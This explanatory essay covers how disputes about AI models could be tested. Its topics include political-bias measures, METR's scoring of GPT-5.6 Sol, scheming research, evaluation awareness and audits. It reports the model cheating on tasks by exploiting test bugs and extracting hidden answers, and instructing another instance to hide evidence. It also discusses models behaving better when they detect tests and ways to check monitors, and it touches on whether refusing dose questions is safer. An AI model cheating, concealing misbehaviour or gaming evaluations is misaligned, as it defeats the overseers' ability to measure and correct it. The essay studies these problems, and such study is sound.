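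The two figures have different denominators. OpenAI's is a share of all answers, including recipes and computer code. But even if only one answer in 100 concerned politics, OpenAI's figure would still mean bias in less than 1% of political answers. The model had also changed between the two studies, though hardly enough to explain such a large gap. Most of the gap probably comes from what each study counted.

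Psychologists say a test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. A test can give precise, repeatable results and still lack construct validity. The measures of political slant are all meant to measure roughly the same thing, but each uses a different definition of a neutral answer.

#### Questionnaires

The Political Compass Test asks people whether they agree with 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". It offers four answers, from strong disagreement to strong agreement, and no neutral one. It then places each person on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian.

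In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave the Political Compass Test to ten models. When the prompt did not force a choice, five of the models chose an option for at most one statement, and even the model that chose most often did not choose for about a quarter of them. In a sample of 100 of these unusable answers, 63% gave arguments for both sides. Most earlier studies had told the model to pick one option, so they often recorded a side that the model would not otherwise have taken.

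The results also depended on small changes in wording. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion, instead of asking how it "perceives" a statement, moved it further across the chart than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. On 19 of the 62 statements, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed when the researchers asked for a short piece of writing with a clear stance. But in the multiple-choice format, both models in the wording test stayed in the left-libertarian quarter whatever the wording, so their general political direction was more stable than their exact position on the chart.

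People still use the test. The Blaze's *Surprise! These top AI bots are politically left wing* reports that an engineer gave it to many current models at least five times each and that nearly all landed on the libertarian left. Repeating the test can't show whether different wording would have changed the results. Grok 4.3 landed on the right, although the same version leaned left in the Washington Post test.

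*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the questionnaire as a consistent basis for comparing many models, and cites evidence that different questionnaires place models on the same side. That evidence supports a claim about how models answer questionnaires, but it can't show what a model will tell a user who asks about the minimum wage.

#### What the companies measure

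OpenAI wrote about 500 questions, covering each of 100 topics from five political angles. A judge model scores the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without a good reason. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% better than the older GPT-4o and o3. Even the reference answers the company wrote to illustrate objectivity did not get a perfect score.

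These faults have no political direction. A chatbot that amplified the anger of left-wing and right-wing users equally would score badly but could still land in the centre of the Political Compass.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares models' answers to 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one for an essay defending Democratic healthcare policy and one for an essay defending the Republican policy. A model is even-handed if it helps equally well with both. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for 97% of pairs, Grok 4 for 96%, two Claude models for 94% and 95%, GPT-5 for 89% and Llama 4 for 66%.

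In Anthropic's comparison, the Claude models ran with their usual system prompt, which tells them to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can make an appreciable difference. Gemini still scored highest, but nobody can tell from these figures how much of GPT-5's lower score was due to the missing prompt.

The scores also depended on the judge. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, as judge, sometimes passed pairs in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. This affected Llama 4's score the most.

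#### What readers think

Slant can also mean the slant that readers perceive. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which more than 10,000 Americans rated answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models as leaning left. Respondents rated OpenAI's models the most left-leaning and xAI's second, while their ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. Andrew Hall, one of the researchers, acknowledges that an accurate answer may not seem neutral to readers.

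Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, ask whether people on both sides of an issue approve of an answer. They first rule out any answer that another one beats, meaning that the other pleases one side more without pleasing the other side less. If s₁ and s₂ are the two sides' average approval on a scale from 0 to 1, then

> neutral answer = the remaining answer with the smallest |s₁ − s₂|

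In the study, 7,434 Americans rated answers on 20 issues without knowing which model had written them. GPT 5.4's ordinary answers scored 0.60 with the more conservative side and 0.72 with the more liberal side. Claude, Gemini and Llama leaned the same way by 0.06 to 0.10. Grok 4.1 was almost perfectly balanced, at 0.60 and 0.61. But an answer with one short paragraph for each side scored 0.68 and 0.69. On average, people on both sides preferred it to Grok's, so balance alone didn't make Grok neutral by this definition.

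An average can also hide large differences. Grok's answers pleased liberals more on abortion and conservatives more on deportation. A user who asks only about deportation does not see the abortion answers that offset the deportation answers in the average. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a voter can likewise count as moderate by having no opinions, mild ones, or strong ones that cancel out.

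Some people object to balance itself. One participant wrote that school vouchers have no second side to consider. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for one that took their side.

Forum AI, the start-up behind the May 2026 news audit, relies on experts instead. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes its rules, which depend on the kind of question. The answer to a "should" question should present both sides, but a user who asks for a one-sided argument should get one. Two experts applying the rules agreed reasonably well on whether an answer was neutral, scoring 0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement much as kappa does. On whether an answer leaned left, right or neither way, they scored 0.65, just below the company's minimum of 0.67.

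#### One answer, several verdicts

Suppose a user asks for an essay arguing for higher taxes on the rich. One chatbot writes a persuasive essay, and another declines to discuss politics.

| Measure | The essay | The refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Political Compass | Outside the test | No usable answer |
| OpenAI | No bias for being one-sided, because the user asked for that | Bias, unless the model had a valid reason |
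| Anthropic | Even-handed if the model writes an equally good essay for the other side | A refusal, which has its own score |
| Readers' ratings | Probably left-leaning | Probably neutral |
| Approval from both sides | Not neutral if a balanced answer would please both sides similarly | Not neutral if another answer would please both sides more |
| Forum AI | Neutral | A failure of neutrality |

People who disagree about these two chatbots may have read the same text. The American government has added another definition of bias. President Trump's "Woke AI" order demands that companies selling to the government offer chatbots free of political bias, but Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that the order defines bias by reference to the government's own position on contentious issues.

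The verdicts on real products differ too.

| Test | OpenAI's model | xAI's Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Readers' ratings, 2025 | Most left-leaning of eight companies | Second most left-leaning |
| Anthropic's pairs, 2025 | 89% even-handed | 96% even-handed |
| Approval from both sides, 2026 | Liberals approve more, by 0.12 | Almost balanced |
| Swedish writing tasks, 2026 | Mostly neutral | Unusual on migration, crime and gender |
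| Naming one candidate, 2026 | Democrats in 97% of answers | Republicans in 92% of answers |

The Swedish results come from Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), which describes about 148,000 texts on 107 issues. Most models were near the middle of Swedish politics, which isn't the middle of American politics. The last row is Convovo's study. The tests used different versions of the models, so some of the differences between rows may be real changes in the models, especially for Grok.

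Slant can also affect what a model searches for. IBTimes UK reports that in Convovo's study, ChatGPT searched more often for candidates' positions on healthcare and abortion, while Grok searched more often for their positions on immigration, taxes and crime. OpenAI's measure would miss this difference because it leaves out web search. A model that gives no opinions may also classify news articles unevenly. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning.

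#### What could still be tested

The measures agree to some extent. Of the five model families in both studies, GPT and Llama were the least even-handed in Anthropic's test and had the biggest approval gaps in the study by Stray and colleagues. Two unrelated rankings would share the same bottom two of five one time in ten, so this is only weak evidence that the two studies measure something in common. A better comparison would run every measure on the same version of each model, with the same settings and in the same week, so that any remaining disagreement would come from the measures.

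Testers should also check whether a judge model uses the definition they gave it. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) removed the definition of neutrality from its judges' instructions, and 86% of their ratings did not change. The models may have ignored the definition, or it may have matched what they already treated as neutral. A tester could find out by giving them a very different definition. If the ratings still hardly changed, the written definition would have little effect on them.

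Röttger and colleagues recommend local claims, which are claims about specific settings. "ChatGPT is left-wing" could become "conservatives approve of the ChatGPT app's answers to ordinary questions about gun control less than liberals do". Both sides could accept a test of that claim. They might still disagree about whether a chatbot ought to please both sides equally, which is a question of values.

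### When the scoring rule decides the number

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried in June to measure how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could handle. The answer was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating.

These figures are 50% time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of the tasks that it completes half the time, where length means how long a task takes a person. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, it isn't how long the model can keep running. METR gives the model tasks of different lengths and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

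> chance of success on a task of length t = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the time horizon and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half.

METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

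| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model tries a 16-hour task ten times, solves it honestly three times, cheats five times and fails twice. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% (three out of five) if the tester drops the cheating runs. So whether 16 hours is above or below the model's horizon depends only on how the tester counts cheating.

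Each rule measures something different. A customer who wants the work done as instructed should count cheating as failure, though this may understate capability, because a model that cheats might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model can get a passing mark by any means, which could interest someone worried about its ability to break out of restrictions. Excluding attempts that involved cheating is a possible compromise, but it removes all the data for several of METR's most informative long tasks.

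The choice of rule also affects rankings. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol ranks roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos under the usual rule. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded that the model was probably not far beyond its rivals, based on the long-term trend and benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI.

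More runs of the same tasks would narrow the intervals without showing which rule to use. Fixing the bugs that the model exploited and running those tasks again would help more. If the model solved the repaired tasks honestly, the low estimate was too low, but if it failed them, the high estimate had measured its skill at finding bugs. METR also thinks that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so testers could compare runs with and without an explicit ban on cheating.

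### When behaviour does not settle the claim

METR also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol concealed misbehaviour. In some incidents that OpenAI had shared with METR, the model tried to instruct another instance of itself to hide evidence. People can agree that these incidents happened and still disagree about whether the model intended to deceive anyone.

Researchers say a model is "scheming" when it covertly and strategically pursues goals that conflict with what people want from it. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They argue that the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too much on anecdotes and description, and had no strong theory of what they were looking for. They urge researchers who study scheming to avoid the same mistakes.

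Research on ape language shows how a closer look at the evidence can change how people interpret it. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, at first believed that his chimpanzee Nim was making sentences in sign language. When he studied the videotapes, he found that Nim was often repeating signs his teachers had just made.

People who study scheming could reply that a hidden file deletion does the same damage whether or not the model intended anything, so developers need to know how often it happens. They could also say that one well-documented case is enough to show that a model can do such a thing, and that developers can't wait for a complete theory of machine intention before deciding whether to release a product.

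These replies justify measuring covert behaviour and guarding against it, but not using the word "strategically" to describe it. That word implies that the behaviour will adapt to circumstances, which can be tested.

Suppose a model often asks another instance to delete a log of its mistakes. It might be pursuing a goal that the log threatens. It might be continuing a familiar story about a rogue AI because something in the prompt resembles one. Or training may have rewarded tidying up files, and the model now does it out of habit.

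| Change to the test | If it has a goal | If it is continuing a story | If it is a habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove wording that suggests a rogue AI | Continues | Mostly stops | Continues |
| Tell it that people already have a copy of the log | Mostly stops | Continues | Continues |
| Block deletion but leave other ways to hide the log | Finds another way | May try another way | Mostly stops |

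Each row needs a controlled comparison with many runs, because a single escape would be another anecdote. The predictions aren't certain, since a model with a goal might not treat the statement about the copy as true, for example. But if deletion stopped whenever it was pointless and took new forms whenever it was blocked, the habit explanation would be hard to defend.

Claims about understanding can often be restated as predictions too. GPT-4 appeared to check whether numbers were prime until Normal Tech gave it composite ones. The useful question was which new numbers GPT-4 would get right, and the two sides could answer that without agreeing on what understanding is.

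The same goes for the claim that a model holds an opinion. If it does, the opinion should stay the same when the prompt is reworded without changing its meaning. When Röttger and colleagues tried ten wordings, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 statements but consistent answers on others. They describe values as "manifested in" a model to avoid suggesting that it has values as people do.

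Whether a model has experiences is much harder to settle. Vanik's report ends with Claude pleading for the return of its ability to think. Models learn from enormous amounts of text in which people describe their feelings, so a system that feels something and one that feels nothing would probably both write such a plea. By Bayes' rule, evidence that is about equally likely in either case hardly changes the odds that the model feels something.

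Researchers can still test whether a model's statements about itself are accurate. They could alter something inside an open-weight model, such as how strongly it represents a certain topic, and see whether the model reports the change. Success would show that the model's reports track its internal state, but not that being in that state feels like anything. No behavioural test that both sides would accept can currently settle that question.

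### When the test changes the behaviour

Evaluation awareness can distort a test of a model in the same way that a marked police car distorts measurements of traffic speed. Drivers slow down when they see the car, so an officer measuring from it will get figures that are too low.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that measured evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. If bad behaviour had fallen over the same run, the model might have improved or just become better at spotting tests. In June 2026, METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol was substantially aware of its situation and reasoned about the test environment.

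Simple arithmetic shows how much this could matter. If a is the share of runs in which the model recognises the test, then

> measured rate = a × rate when aware + (1 − a) × rate when unaware

In the worst case, the model never misbehaves when it is aware that it is being tested. Its rate of bad behaviour when unaware is then the measured rate divided by 1 − a, where a is the share of test runs in which it is aware. If a test finds bad behaviour in 1% of runs and the model is aware in half of all runs, the rate when unaware is 2%.

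| Runs in which the model recognises the test | Highest possible rate when unaware |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02% |
| 20.6% | 1.26% |
| 98.9% | 91% |

If the awareness figures are complete, even 20.6% makes little difference. But the measured 1% rules out almost nothing at the level in the last row, which is the share of standard test items that GPT-5.2 recognised when researchers asked it to tell tests from real use.

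Neither way of measuring test awareness is fully reliable. Reading the model's reasoning misses cases where it recognises the test but doesn't write that down. Asking the model directly may make it consider a possibility it would otherwise have ignored.

Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the test environment and still cheated at a record rate. Some of its cheating depended on knowing about the test, since a model can't look for hidden answers unless it suspects they exist.

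Testers can measure how awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour by giving it the same task with and without obvious signs of a test, such as invented company names or a suspiciously convenient password. If misbehaviour is more common without the signs, the original test understated it. If the rates are equal, either awareness doesn't matter or the model detected other signs. Replaying real conversations, as OpenAI does, avoids most of these signs but can't easily cover long tasks that use tools.

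This problem can make good results ambiguous. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught GPT-5.6 Sol's undesirable behaviour, because this suggested that the company would also catch worse behaviour. But METR also wrote that it could become more concerned if future models showed much less of this behaviour, since they might have learned to evade detection. Someone who already distrusts the model could then take either a good or a bad result as confirming their suspicion.

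The two sides could avoid this problem by testing the detection system directly. Researchers could train a model to misbehave secretly in known ways, mix its work with ordinary work, and count how many cases the company's monitors catch. If the monitors caught 95 of 100 planted cases, finding few cases in ordinary use would be good evidence that such behaviour was rare. If they caught only 10, it would be very weak evidence. The planted cases would have to resemble what a real model might do, and people could reasonably disagree about whether they did.

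### When the deciding records are private

Several questions from earlier disputes have definite answers that only the company involved can give. Anthropic could say what share of Claude Code sessions lost their earlier reasoning in the spring of 2026, and OpenAI could say how often its April 2025 update flattered people. Outsiders cannot recover either number by running new tests, because those versions are gone.

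Goldfarb and colleagues argue that companies can't credibly evaluate their own products, just as they can't audit their own accounts. Forum AI has an interest in that conclusion, since independent evaluation is its business. It also keeps its test questions private so that companies can't tune their models to them. That is sensible, but outsiders then have to trust Forum AI instead of the developer. Anthropic has published its political test, and Stray and colleagues have released their questions, answers and ratings, so anyone can check those results.

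METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much access a well-placed outsider could get in 2026. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version without the usual safeguards, the model's unedited reasoning, and answers to questions about its safety. But METR did not list users' conversations among the things it received, so its evaluation can't show how often ordinary users encounter a given behaviour.

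METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report. METR says OpenAI's review did not change the report's conclusions or tone. But it adds that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on private information, and that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight. The same terms applied when METR evaluated an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

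METR's openness about these terms makes its report more credible, but if a company can block bad results, the published results will look better than the full set. An agreement could reduce this problem by setting the questions and the publication date before the work starts, and limiting the company's review to trade secrets and users' privacy.

An auditor could settle a dispute about rates without publishing anyone's conversations. The company could let the auditor draw a random sample of conversations on the company's own computers, label them under a rule both sides had agreed on, and take away only the totals. The auditor would also need the dated record of changes to the model, system prompt and settings, and a way to confirm that the sample was drawn from all the traffic. METR similarly says that nobody can rule out hidden misbehaviour without deep access to a company's internal systems.

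Volunteers can supply part of the evidence when a company doesn't help. Just before the midterms, 160 ChatGPT users did this for Princeton CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). Their accounts showed how memory affected the answers, but not what OpenAI had changed or what happened in the accounts of people who didn't volunteer.

### When the claim is about people's lives

In the Princeton audit, turning memory on moved ChatGPT's answers towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations. The follow-up after the election found weaker evidence of this shift. People could cite the shift as evidence that ChatGPT is dividing the country, or cite its small size to argue that the worry is overblown. ChatGPT's answers alone can't settle this dispute, because it is about what people came to believe and how they voted.

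To test it, researchers could randomly assign volunteers to have memory on or off for the months before an election and ask them afterwards how they voted. If the vote was close to even, detecting a shift of one percentage point would take about 39,000 people in each group. If researchers also asked about voting intentions at the start, and these correlated at 0.9 with the final votes, about 7,500 in each group would be enough. The audit's 160 people were enough to measure ChatGPT's answers but too few to measure their effect on an election.

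Claims about mental health have an additional problem. OpenAI can count the users who show signs of emotional attachment to ChatGPT, but the count can't show whether ChatGPT makes some people lonelier or lonely people use it more, because both would produce the same logs. Researchers could randomly encourage some volunteers to use it less, then compare the loneliness of everyone in the two groups, including those who ignored the advice. Comparing only the people who cut down would bring back the original problem, because they may have been less attached to begin with.

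Some trials would be wrong to run, such as one that assigns people with suicidal thoughts to a chatbot that encourages their worst impulses. Researchers can instead use changes that companies make anyway, such as an update that reaches some users a few weeks before others. If the company chose the early users at random and recorded who they were, researchers could later compare how the two groups fared, with the users' consent. This again depends on the company's cooperation.

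A user whose chatbot encouraged them to leave their job might never tell it how that turned out. If they stop using the chatbot, a company that sees only conversations can't tell them from a satisfied customer who no longer needs help.

Neither the nurse nor the colleague disputes the number of refusals, but the colleague thinks it is safer for the app to send people to a pharmacist. That is also a claim about what happens to people, and counting refusals can't test it. Some people who get no dose will phone a pharmacist, some will read the leaflet and some will guess. The pharmacy chain could find out by asking customers for permission to call them the next day, then phoning a random sample of those who got a dose and those who didn't. It would have to match the two groups on what they had asked to compare them fairly. If many of the people who got no dose had guessed, the colleague would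 have a reason to change his mind.
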